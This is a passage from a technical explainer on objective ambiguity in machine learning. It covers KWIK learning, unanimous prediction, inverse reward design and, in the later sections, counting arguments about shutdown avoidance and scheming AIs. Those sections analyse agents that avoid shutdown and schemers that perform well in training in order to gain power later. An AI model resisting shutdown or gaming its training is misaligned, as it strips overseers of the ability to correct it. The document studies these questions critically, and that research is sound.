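Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the remaining inputs on which h disagrees with any one consistent rule make up at most a fraction ε of all the new inputs. The true rule is consistent, so the remaining inputs that h gets wrong make up at most that fraction too.

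The algorithm also rejects few inputs from the training distribution, because it never rejects a training example. For intervals, with 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits errors on the new distribution to 8.9% and rejections on the training distribution to 4.5%. The number of examples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², compared with about 1/ε in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require this faster growth.

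They also tested a version of the method on handwritten letters. After training on lower-case letters only, it was highly accurate on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

The share of new inputs that the learner rejects has no fixed limit. It can exceed the rejection rate on the training distribution by as much as the *total variation distance* between the training and new distributions, which is 1 when they have no inputs in common. If every new CoinRun level has the coin away from the end, Rejectron may reject them all.

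### When does a disagreement between objectives matter?

Unlike labels, which either match or differ, objectives can differ in ways that don't affect behaviour. Suppose objectives R and R′ both fit the training data, every return lies between 0 and 1, and an agent must choose between A and B in three new situations.

| Situation | Rewards under R | Rewards under R′ | Loss under R from following R′ | Loss under R′ from following R |
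|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 0.4, B: 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | A: 0.50, B: 0.51 | A: 0.51, B: 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Third | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the first situation, the objectives differ on both rewards, but B is the best choice under either. A learner that waits for agreement on reward values, as the row-space test requires, would stop here unnecessarily. In the second, the best actions differ, but choosing the wrong one loses little reward. Following the wrong objective loses a lot of reward only in the third situation, and only if R is the intended objective.

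To measure disagreement by its cost, we can take the largest regret that a policy optimal for one member incurs under another. In a situation x, this is

D(x) = max over R, R′ in V and π optimal for R′ of [ J*_R(x) − J_R(π, x) ],

where J_R(π, x) is the expected return of π under R, and J*_R(x) is the best possible return under R. D(x) is 0 in the first situation, 0.01 in the second and 1 in the third. The C-distinguishing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same comparison for one intended objective and one proxy. D(x) extends it to every pair, for a designer who does not know which member is intended. If D(x) is at most 0.01 and V contains the intended objective, an agent that acts optimally for any member loses at most 0.01.

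For ordinary prediction, *Importance Weighted Active Learning* makes a similar change by generalising the disagreement coefficient to arbitrary loss functions. The generalised coefficient averages the largest difference in loss at each input instead of counting the inputs on which labels differ.

D(x) depends heavily on the test of consistency. If the test admits constant reward functions, D(x) is as large as possible in every situation, even in training, because every policy is optimal for a constant reward, including the worst policy for R. Requiring a reward function to have the same set of optimal policies as R in training avoids this.

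An agent can have a good option even when D(x) is large. Suppose R gives 1 for A and 0 for B, R′ gives 0 for A and 1 for B, and both give 0.9 for C. Then D(x) is 1, but an agent that chooses C loses only 0.1 under either objective.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

An agent's behaviour in a new situation also depends on what it expects its actions to cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict when they know the agent's objective but not its beliefs about new environments. The observer is therefore uncertain over a set of world models instead of a set of reward functions.

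In this setting, the agent is assumed to act as though it maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model. The observer can see the utility the agent receives, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is assumed to be *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. Many models can meet this condition and still make different predictions when the environment changes.

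In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Blood pressure has two levels. At one of them, which 40% of patients in training have, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that puts them at this level.

For the 40% who would have had this level anyway, the training data show what each treatment does. For the other 60%, the data do not show what would happen at the new level, so the system might expect any success rate from 0 to 1 among them. Its overall expected success rate is then between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The *preference gap*, the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, can range from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two models that produce identical training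 data. One predicts success rates of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, and the other predicts 0.4 and 0.8.

For an intervention that sets a variable Z to z, when the agent sees no other information about the case, their general bound is

gap between d and d* ≥ P_d(Z = z) E_d[Y | z] − ( P_d*(Z = z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(Z = z) ).

Here Y is utility, d and d* are two decisions, and the subscripts show which decision the agent took in training. The first term assumes that d always fails in the cases the training data don't cover, and the terms in brackets assume that d* always succeeds there. If the result is positive, the observer can rule out d*. If the result is zero or negative for every alternative d, then under some model that fits the data, d* is at least as good as all of them.

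The bound therefore depends heavily on how common the new condition was in training. If a share p of patients had the relevant blood pressure and the treatments worked as before, the lower bound would be p − (0.5p + 1 − p) = 1.5p − 1. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if p were above two thirds. As p approaches zero, the bound approaches −1, the lowest possible value. CoinRun levels with the coin away from the end never occurred in training, so such bounds would not help predict the agent's behavior there.

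Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments can tighten the bounds. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, every gap could be as low as −1, so the observer cannot rule out any decision. The bounds also widen if the agent's model is slightly wrong about training. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the model's probabilities to differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the lower bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 fell from −0.4 to about −0.55.

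The agent may also have learned a proxy Y* instead of the intended measure Y. Without an assumption about how the two are related, an observer cannot infer the agent's preferences in the new environment from its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues assume that Y and Y* are correlated in training, so that a patient who does well by Y also does well by Y* with probability at least α. The observer does not need to know whether this correlation holds in the new environment, because the bounds already allow for the worst case. With α = 0.9, the lower bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 becomes 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64.

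However, this bound can never rule out a treatment, because subtracting 1 from α times a probability never gives a positive number. The assumption limits how often the proxy misses a real success, but not how often it counts a failure as a success. A proxy that counts every outcome as a success satisfies the assumption perfectly, and an agent with that proxy has no reason to prefer either treatment.

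An observer can sometimes predict the agent's choice if the proxy's errors are limited in both directions. Suppose the proxy also counts at most 10% of real failures as successes, for either treatment, and 90% of training patients had the relevant blood pressure. Treatment 1 then has an expected proxy success rate of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For treatment 0, the rate is at most 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.595. The gap is at least 0.215, so the observer can predict that the agent will choose treatment 1 without knowing exactly which proxy it learned.

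## Can a learner recognise the ambiguity and ask?

A learner that answers only when all the remaining rules agree may go on declining forever. If someone gives it the right answer each time it declines, it learns from that answer, and for some classes of rules we can put an upper bound on how many times it will decline.

### The knows-what-it-knows model

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a model of learning known as KWIK. An environment picks a true function h* from a class H that the learner knows. It then presents inputs one at a time, and for each input x the learner has two options:

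1. It gives an answer, which must be within ε of h*(x). A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure.
2. It outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and then sees the correct answer or a noisy observation of it.

The learner may fail with probability at most δ, and the number of times it outputs ⊥ must stay below a fixed bound. The environment can choose h* and every input to make the task as hard as possible, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed. Li and colleagues wanted this property because an agent's own actions influence which inputs it gets next.

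If H is finite and the answers contain no noise, the learner can use the *enumeration algorithm*. It keeps the whole version space and evaluates each function in it on x. If the functions all agree, it gives their answer. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥, receives the correct answer and removes every function that gave a different one. Each time, this removes at least one function and never the true one, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

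With three conjunctions left after the third coloured object, the learner can refuse at most twice, once about a yellow square and possibly once about a grey round object.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One unknown patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second unknown patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm declines at most 379 times.

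### Linear rewards

When rewards are linear in d known features, H is infinite, but the learner can use the row-space test instead of enumeration. It predicts the reward if the new feature vector is a linear combination of vectors whose rewards it has observed, and otherwise it outputs ⊥. Each ⊥ adds a linearly independent vector to the observed set, which can hold at most d of them, so without noise the learner outputs ⊥ at most d times.

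Li and colleagues compare this learner with ordinary regression in a navigation task. An agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths. Each edge has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know the true weights, which are (1, 2, 0). It first takes the middle path, at a total cost of 13, and finds that an edge with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) also fit these costs exactly. They give the top path a cost of 14, so an agent that relies on them stays on the middle path forever, even though the top path's true cost is 12.

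The KWIK learner can deduce that an edge with features (0, 1, 1) has cost 3 − 1 = 2 under all consistent weights. For (0, 0, 1), which occurs on the top path, it outputs ⊥. The agent then provisionally assumes this edge has zero cost, tries the top path and finds that it has the lowest cost.

Assuming the best about an unknown edge is sensible when the worst outcome is an inefficient trip, but it is a bad policy if the edge might lead over a cliff. The KWIK model specifies when a learner should admit ignorance, but the designer still has to decide what the agent does next.

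A learner refuses to predict more often when its observations are noisy. To estimate a coin's probability of landing heads to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, Li and colleagues' learner needs (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 that is 185 tosses, whereas one exact answer would be enough. For d-dimensional linear functions with noise, their bound on the number of refusals grows as d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

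### The price of never being wrong

Some classes are easy to learn if the learner may make a few mistakes, but impractical to learn if it may make none. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers functions on strings of n bits that are true for exactly one string. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "false" until it is wrong, and after that one mistake it knows which string is the true one. A KWIK learner may not make mistakes, so it has to decline on every new string until it meets the true one or only one string is left. This can take 2ⁿ − 1 refusals, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20.

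The class of objectives with rare exceptions has the same problem, because a KWIK learner has to ask about each level it hasn't seen. Even for conjunctions over n yes-or-no properties, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) refusals, according to Li and colleagues, while a learner that guesses "false" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow a small number of mistakes, k. For k = 1, their learner counts how many functions in the version space give each answer. If fewer than √|H| functions give the minority answer, it predicts the majority answer. Otherwise it declines to answer. Each refusal removes at least √|H| functions, so the learner can refuse at most √|H| times before its first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √|H| functions, and the learner then uses the enumeration algorithm on those, for a total of at most 2√|H| refusals.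 For general k, the bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

| Mistakes allowed | Most refusals for a class of 1,000,000 functions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

With 20 mistakes, the learner can always answer with the majority, because each mistake removes at least half of the functions.

Allowing one mistake reduces the number of questions by 998,000, but the theorem covers only the number of mistakes, not the harm they do. An adversary can choose the inputs, so the one mistake may occur where it does the most harm. The learner in this version of the model also sees the correct answer after every prediction, so someone has to notice when a prediction is wrong.

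### Inductive ambiguity identification

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) proposed *inductive ambiguity identification* as a research goal for alignment. The goal is a system that detects cases its training data leave undetermined and queries the user only when necessary.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a well-known parable about a network that the US army supposedly trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and that the network had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier identified types of bugs on microscope slides by the size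 of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were prepared.

Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that detects that it has no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and asks. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis for tank type and another for brightness would ask, because the two hypotheses label a bright picture of an American tank differently. It would also cope if the Soviets started disguising their tanks in response to the classifier, which would break guarantees that assume independent draws from one distribution.

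They consider weaker guarantees inadequate because a single error could be highly undesirable in the settings they have in mind. *Conformal prediction*, for instance, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, under an assumption only slightly weaker than independent draws.

Taylor and colleagues themselves raise serious objections to relying on KWIK. One is that realizability may fail, meaning the true function is outside H. Li and colleagues require the limit on refusals to hold even then, but the learner's answers can be wrong, and it may give them with full confidence. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the institute where Taylor and her co-authors worked, says that the actual universe won't be in the hypothesis class because hypotheses have to fit inside the learner.

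Szita and Szepesvári proposed an *agnostic* version of KWIK in 2011 that handles some cases of this kind. But Taylor and colleagues point out that it may need exponentially many labels in the number of dimensions, even for linear functions. Without realizability, the learner may therefore again have to ask a very large number of questions, as it did with the single-string functions.

MIRI's talk suggests a weaker assumption instead. Let Q be the system's prior probability distribution over functions and P an unknown "true" prior. The system's prior contains a *grain of truth* if, for some number k and every function f,

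Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

Suppose an action has a loss L(f) ≥ 0 when f is the true function. Its expected loss under P is Σ P(f)L(f), which is at most k Σ Q(f)L(f). A system with access only to Q can therefore keep the expected loss under P below a given limit by keeping the expected loss under Q below 1/k of that limit. With k = 100, it can keep the chance of a catastrophe under P below 1% by acting only when the chance under Q is below 0.01%, and asking otherwise.

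This is an improvement, since Q can be badly wrong and still satisfy the condition. But Q must give some probability to every function that has nonzero probability under P, and a large k makes the system ask almost all the time. In 2017, MIRI described its results as initial and the work as incomplete.

Rich hypothesis classes are another obstacle. Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables, and Taylor and colleagues left extending them to neural networks as an open problem. They saw Bayesian classifiers as a possible solution. A classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter would automatically be uncertain about a bright American tank. The difficulty is including the right variables and tracking their probabilities efficiently.

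Questions also take people's time, and the enumeration algorithm asks about any disagreement, however trivial. For objectives, a designer could have the learner ask only when D(x), the largest loss from following the wrong member of the version space, exceeds some threshold. This would reduce questions about harmless differences, but it would not help with a class in which getting any rare exception wrong causes a large loss.

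### Unanimous prediction with two models

For linear models, checking two members of a version space can be enough to tell whether all of them agree, even when the class is large. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, used this to build a system that translates questions into database queries and returns "don't know" unless all consistent translations agree.

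The system treats a question as a collection of words and a query as a collection of symbols. Each word contributes a fixed set of symbols, but the training examples don't show which word contributes which. Suppose they translate "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Subtracting the words of the first phrase from those of the second and adding those of the third gives the words of "area of Ohio", so this phrase passes the row-space test. The same arithmetic on the symbols gives the only translation that fits the examples, even though the system never determines which symbols "of" contributes.

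Khani and colleagues also use a version in which no word can contribute a negative number of symbols. The consistent mappings then form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, and a system could test each new question by solving two optimization problems. To avoid solving them, they choose one mapping inside the polytope and a second at random from a small ball around it that also lies inside the polytope. If the consistent mappings disagree about a question, those that agree with the first mapping lie on a slice with at least one dimension fewer, and the second mapping has zero probability of landing on that slice. So if the two mappings agree, all consistent mappings agree, with probability 1.

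In the coin example, the weights consistent with training lie on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Suppose we compare (0.5, 0.5) with a random second point on the line, say (0.53, 0.47). Both give 1 for a coin at the end, but they give 0.5 and 0.53 for a coin alone. Even this small difference proves that training did not determine the value of a coin alone.

Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. It gave complete queries for 59% of the test questions and made no errors. The best existing system had precision and recall of 91.1%, so it answered far more questions but got some wrong.

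Real questions violate the assumption that each word contributes fixed symbols, so the theorem doesn't explain the perfect score. That score is based on only about 165 answers, so the true error rate could still be nearly 2%. Khani and colleagues reduced the violations by using pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, since "largest" means something different for a river than for a city. They also discarded training examples that the model could not fit exactly.

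A learner can use the same test to choose what to ask. It learns nothing from the translation of a question inside the row space, so Khani and colleagues requested translations only for questions outside the row space. They reached the same recall with half as many labelled examples as when they chose questions at random.

### Acting cautiously instead of asking

A robot can't always wait for an answer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the reward function it was given as evidence about what the designer wants, and avoid outcomes whose value that evidence leaves uncertain.

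In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She forgets to mention lava, and none of her test environments contain it. When the robot later encounters lava, it will drive straight through if it takes the reward function literally, because lava carries no penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the true weights on the features and w̃ the weights Alice wrote. A robot that optimizes w̃ in training collects average feature totals φ̃. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

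P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the reward functions she could have written. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each w.

Training contains no lava, so the total for lava in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, reading her reward function doesn't change its beliefs about lava. It ignores the zero weight she gave lava because she had no reason to think about lava when she wrote it.

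The robot then needs a rule for acting on these beliefs. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 8. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible weights for lava.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
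| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes the average still drives through the lava, while one that maximizes the worst case takes the detour, so uncertainty alone does not make a robot cautious. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to compute a cautious plan, including taking the worst case for each state or for the whole route, or comparing each state with a reference point.

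Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning in grid worlds with four kinds of terrain. In some of these worlds, the designer had no feature for lava, and the robot had to work from raw observations. They report that their method did substantially better than a robot that optimised the reward as written.

They also created a correlation like the one between the coin and the end of the level. Two sensors always agreed about terrain in training, but in the test some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Similarly, a cautious agent would prefer a coin at the end of a level to a coin alone, because the coin at the end is worth 1 under all consistent weights. But suppose it had to choose between a coin alone and the end alone, and considered only the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both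 options would be worth 0 in the worst case, so caution would give it no reason to choose either, and it would have to ask.

More evidence from the designer can make the robot less timid. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the method combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. If lava occurs in one environment, lava's weight no longer depends only on the prior. But the method normally plans for the average case, so the robot would take the direct route in the table.

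All these methods need a model of the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the learner must know which reward functions the designer could have chosen from and how the agent would behave under each. If no feature or raw observation separates lava from dirt, the robot has no uncertainty about lava to act on. Inverse reward design also addresses a different failure from the one in CoinRun, where the designers' reward was correct. The trained CoinRun policy did not plan with a probability distribution over rewards that could have been adjusted to make it more cautious.

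### Training several networks

For neural networks, nobody can enumerate the version space or describe it as a polytope. Instead, a designer can train several networks on the same data and have the system ask for help when they disagree. Networks often find similar solutions, so the designer can also train each to fit the labelled data while penalising agreement on unlabelled new inputs. One network might then learn "coin" and another "end of the level", and a single level with the coin elsewhere would show which to keep. Armstrong and colleagues' method for CoinRun also learns several objectives that fit the training levels and then chooses between them.

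The penalty works only if the unlabelled inputs include distinguishing situations, and even then it doesn't guarantee that any of the networks has learned the intended objective. Suppose two networks each learn one of the 64 rules that fit the first two coloured objects. One learns "yellow", and the other learns a rule that gives the opposite answer for each of the six unseen kinds of object. If the designer intends "round", then "yellow" is right about two of the six and the other rule is right about four. If the designer then labels a yellow round object on the left as rewarded, that correct label selects "yellow", the worse of the two rules.

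Without such a penalty, all the networks in a group can miss the same alternative, for two reasons. The first is chance. If each training run has a 5% probability of producing a network that follows the coin, there is a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance that none of ten runs will.

The second is a shared bias, which more runs don't remove. Suppose we fit weights (w₁, w₂) to the coin example by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The only informative example is (1, 1) with reward 1, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and their difference never changes. If all the initial weights are within 0.01 of zero, the difference is at most 0.02, and every run ends with a value between 0.49 and 0.51 for a coin alone. A hundred such models would all assign about half a point to a coin alone, although the training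 data permit any value.

Khani and colleagues' test would detect the ambiguity even here, because it counts any difference between its two mappings as proof. But networks trained on real data rarely fit it exactly, so they differ slightly on almost every input, including those where the training data determine the answer. A designer who compares networks therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a tolerance of 0.05 would hide this one. The test also draws its second mapping at random from a ball that extends in every direction the data leave open, whereas separate training runs may all end in the same small part of the version space. A committee of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, for example, would rarely have disagreed.

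### Asking before it is too late

A single agent might instead ask for help when it is unsure of itself, but that does not test whether its objective is ambiguous. The CoinRun critic's estimates of future reward did not depend noticeably on the coin, so an agent that asked whenever those estimates looked unusual would have had no reason to ask about a coin it was passing.

Language models can say that they don't know something, but they are often wrong about what they know. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases, and proposes using reinforcement learning to improve this self-knowledge. A model that knew its competence perfectly could still misgeneralize, because it might be able to do either of two tasks well and not notice that its instructions don't specify which one the user wants.

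Asking also requires a teacher who is available before the agent acts. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, uses a framework that combines KWIK with learning from mistakes, for agents that learn partly from a teacher and partly by exploring. Whether learning from mistakes is acceptable depends on whether the mistakes can be undone. The robot can recover from taking an inefficient path but not from driving into lava, so it has to ask about lava first.

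The teacher must also know the answer. A system may be unable to tell whether its objective is to report the truth about code or to report an engineer's verdict on it. If it asks the engineer about code with a fault too subtle for him to find, he will say the code is correct. A KWIK learner treats that reply as the true answer, so it eliminates the objective of reporting the truth and keeps the objective of reporting the engineer's verdict.

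## What can be concluded by counting the objectives in the set?

A designer who can't remove the ambiguity would benefit from knowing what the trained system will probably do. Friedl and colleagues' lemma gives no probabilities, and counting is one way to try to estimate them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of the argument: if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

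If every possible rule is allowed, we can't conclude anything about the unseen coloured objects by counting the rules that fit, because those rules split evenly on each object. The count can be uneven, though, when a new situation offers one option of one kind and several of another.

### Rearranging the rewards

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate this with Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and reaches a cherry, or he survives and reaches an apple. An agent assigns these outcomes the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A fruit has the highest utility in four of the six possible orders, and death has the highest in the other two.

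The *orbit* of a list of utilities or rewards is the set of all its rearrangements. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem compares how many members of an orbit lead an agent to choose from a set of options A with how many lead it to choose from another set B. Suppose each of n different permutations turns every member that favours A into one that favours B. If all the resulting lists are allowed and no two coincide, each member favouring A yields n distinct members favouring B, so the orbit contains at least n times as many members favouring B as favouring A. In Pac-Man, n is 2 because we can swap the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple.

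The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise utility, such as one that picks an outcome at random, or one that dies only if its setting, a number from 1 to 6, is 1. It doesn't cover an agent that dies at every setting.

Turner and Tadepalli call survival power-seeking because it keeps more outcomes available. But designers don't choose utilities by shuffling them, and a designer who wants Pac-Man to die can pick either of the two orders that lead to his death. Krakovna and Kramar therefore apply the theorem only to the goals that still fit after training, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

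### The shutdown theorem

Suppose an agent enters a new state after training, where one action always leads to a shutdown state and the other actions lead elsewhere. The agent can collect the shutdown state's reward only once. Other states are *recurrent*, meaning that some policy returns to them again and again with probability 1, so the agent can collect their rewards repeatedly.

Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. If the agent reaches a room at step m and then stays there,

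V = γ^(m−1)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^(m−1)/(1 − γ).

For a room next door and γ = 0.9, V is 10.

Suppose that V is above 1, that no reward is negative, and that shutdown is the best choice under some goal. The shutdown reward must then be at least V times the room's reward, so it is the larger of the two. If we swap the two rewards, the room has the larger one and the agent can collect it more than once, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.

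Each recurrent state with V above 1 allows one such swap. If the agent can reach n of these states, then by the theorem it avoids shutdown under at least n goals for each goal under which it chooses shutdown. It therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

Take three rooms next door, X, Y and Z, with γ = 0.9. Staying in a room earns ten times its reward.

| Goal | Shutdown | X | Y | Z | Best choice |
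|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Shutdown, 12 against 10 |
| Swap with X | 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0 | X, 120 against 1 |
| Swap with Y | 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 0 | Y, 120 against 0.5 |
| Swap with Z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | Z, 120 against 0 |

These four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown is best in the six arrangements that give it the reward of 12, so the agent avoids it in the other 18, or exactly 75%. With rewards of 12, 6, 3 and 0, the agent avoids shutdown in all 24 arrangements, because some room is always worth at least 60.

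A higher discount factor adds more distant states to the count. V exceeds 1 for rooms up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. With 99 such rooms, at least 99% of the goals avoid shutdown.

"Avoiding shutdown" covers every action except the one that leads to the shutdown state, so it includes both an agent that fights its operators and one that simply continues its work.

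### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar make these simplifying assumptions:

- Training gives the agent a goal, and a reward function can represent it.
- Training draws this goal uniformly from the goal set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The number of arrangements that favour shutdown depends on the sign of the rewards. If the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, shutdown has a return of at least −4 and staying in a room has a return of at most −10, so all 24 arrangements favour shutdown. Training might not determine the sign. If no action in a training state leads to an unseen state, we can subtract 5 from every unseen state's reward without changing which actions are best in training.

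Some non-negative goals are also exceptions. If a goal gives zero reward to every state the agent can reach from the new one, swapping rewards changes nothing and the agent is indifferent to shutdown. A goal that values only states from training is one example.

The proof also works only if every swap keeps the goal in the set. The earlier example of an unused door showed that this can fail, which can change the share of goals that avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent could have taken a one-way door into room X in training, but always did something worth 50 instead. A goal that gives X a reward of 12 makes the door worth 120, so it doesn't fit this behaviour. That removes six of the 24 arrangements in the table's example. Of the 18 that remain, 12 avoid shutdown, so the share falls from three quarters to two thirds. If the agent had also ignored doors to Y and Z, only the six arrangements that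 favour shutdown would remain.

CoinRun has no such door. In a more connected world, if an agent could have gone almost anywhere but stayed where it was, that is evidence against goals that reward leaving.

### A share needs a measure

Each orbit is finite, but the goal set is infinite because it contains every positive multiple of each of its goals. No uniform probability distribution exists over all those multiples, so "most goals" has no meaning until someone chooses a *measure*, a rule that gives each part of the set a size.

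The bound of n/(n + 1) holds for any probability measure that treats a goal and its swapped versions alike, apart from goals that leave the agent indifferent. Other measures give other answers. These are some for the choice between shutdown and the three rooms, with γ = 0.9:

| How we draw the goal | Share that avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Four separate rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1 | 99.975% |
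| Two feature weights, for "shut down" and "in a room", each uniform between 0 and 1 | 95% |
| A reward for one of the four states, picked at random | 75% |
| A program, with shorter programs more likely | 27% |
| Four separate rewards, each uniform between −1 and 0 | 14% |

In the fourth row, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, the chance of writing it by flipping a coin ℓ times. Assuming that "reward shutdown" takes 5 bits and rewarding a particular room takes 8, shutdown has weight 1/32 and the three rooms together have 3/256. Different lengths would give a different share.

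Redundant descriptions also change the count. If the shortest program for a goal leaves ten bits of a file unused, that goal appears 1,024 times in a count of files. Neural networks have a lot of this redundancy. For example, there are about 3.6 million ways to reorder ten units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A count of parameter settings therefore gives more weight to goals that a network can implement in many ways, which a count of reward vectors doesn't do.

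### Does training draw goals at random?

Krakovna and Kramar take up Rohin Shah's 2023 demand that a definition of "objective" be both *probable* and *predictive*. A definition is probable if trained systems are likely to have objectives in that sense, and predictive if knowing a system's objective lets us anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

The goal set alone predicts little about behaviour. In a CoinRun level with the coin in a new place, a goal in the set can give any reward to any state. If training picked a goal from the set at random, the agent could head almost anywhere, and different training runs should produce very different behaviour. But the trained agents generally ran to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar's prediction could still hold, because it requires only that the agent avoid shutdown, wherever it goes instead.

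The claim that the result is probable is harder to defend. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli repeat Turner's warning against assuming that a trained network pursues reward. The shutdown model also leaves out the learning process, including the starting parameters, the order of training examples and which goals an algorithm learns easily. It would therefore give the same 75% for an algorithm that could never learn a goal opposed to shutdown as for one that always learned such a goal.

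### Counting schemers

A better-known counting argument concerns systems that understand their own training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a *schemer* as an AI that tries to perform well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later.

Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins within an episode. A system that isn't scheming can do well if it values those coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, and it has a reason to collect coins now if poor performance would lead training to change that goal. So if scheming is a good strategy, far more long-term goals than goals about coins are consistent with the behaviour seen in training.

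Carlsmith calls the direct step from this to "training probably selects a schemer" the *strict* counting argument, and he doesn't make it. The step assumes that training selects among individual models roughly at random, but training may favour a whole class of them. In his analogy, even if there are ten Chinese restaurants near Bob for every Mexican one, Bob may choose a Mexican one because he prefers the food.

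He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large count. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal that fits, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the space of goals, a hundred steps could cancel the advantage. A very large training run may have over a million steps. The ratio is invented, and the steps help only if training favours non-schemers in some way. It might do so because schemers have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may lower their performance.

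Carlsmith does find a *hazy* counting argument persuasive: many different goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. Based on this and other considerations, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level, and has been through standard training on long, varied tasks.

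### A parallel argument about overfitting

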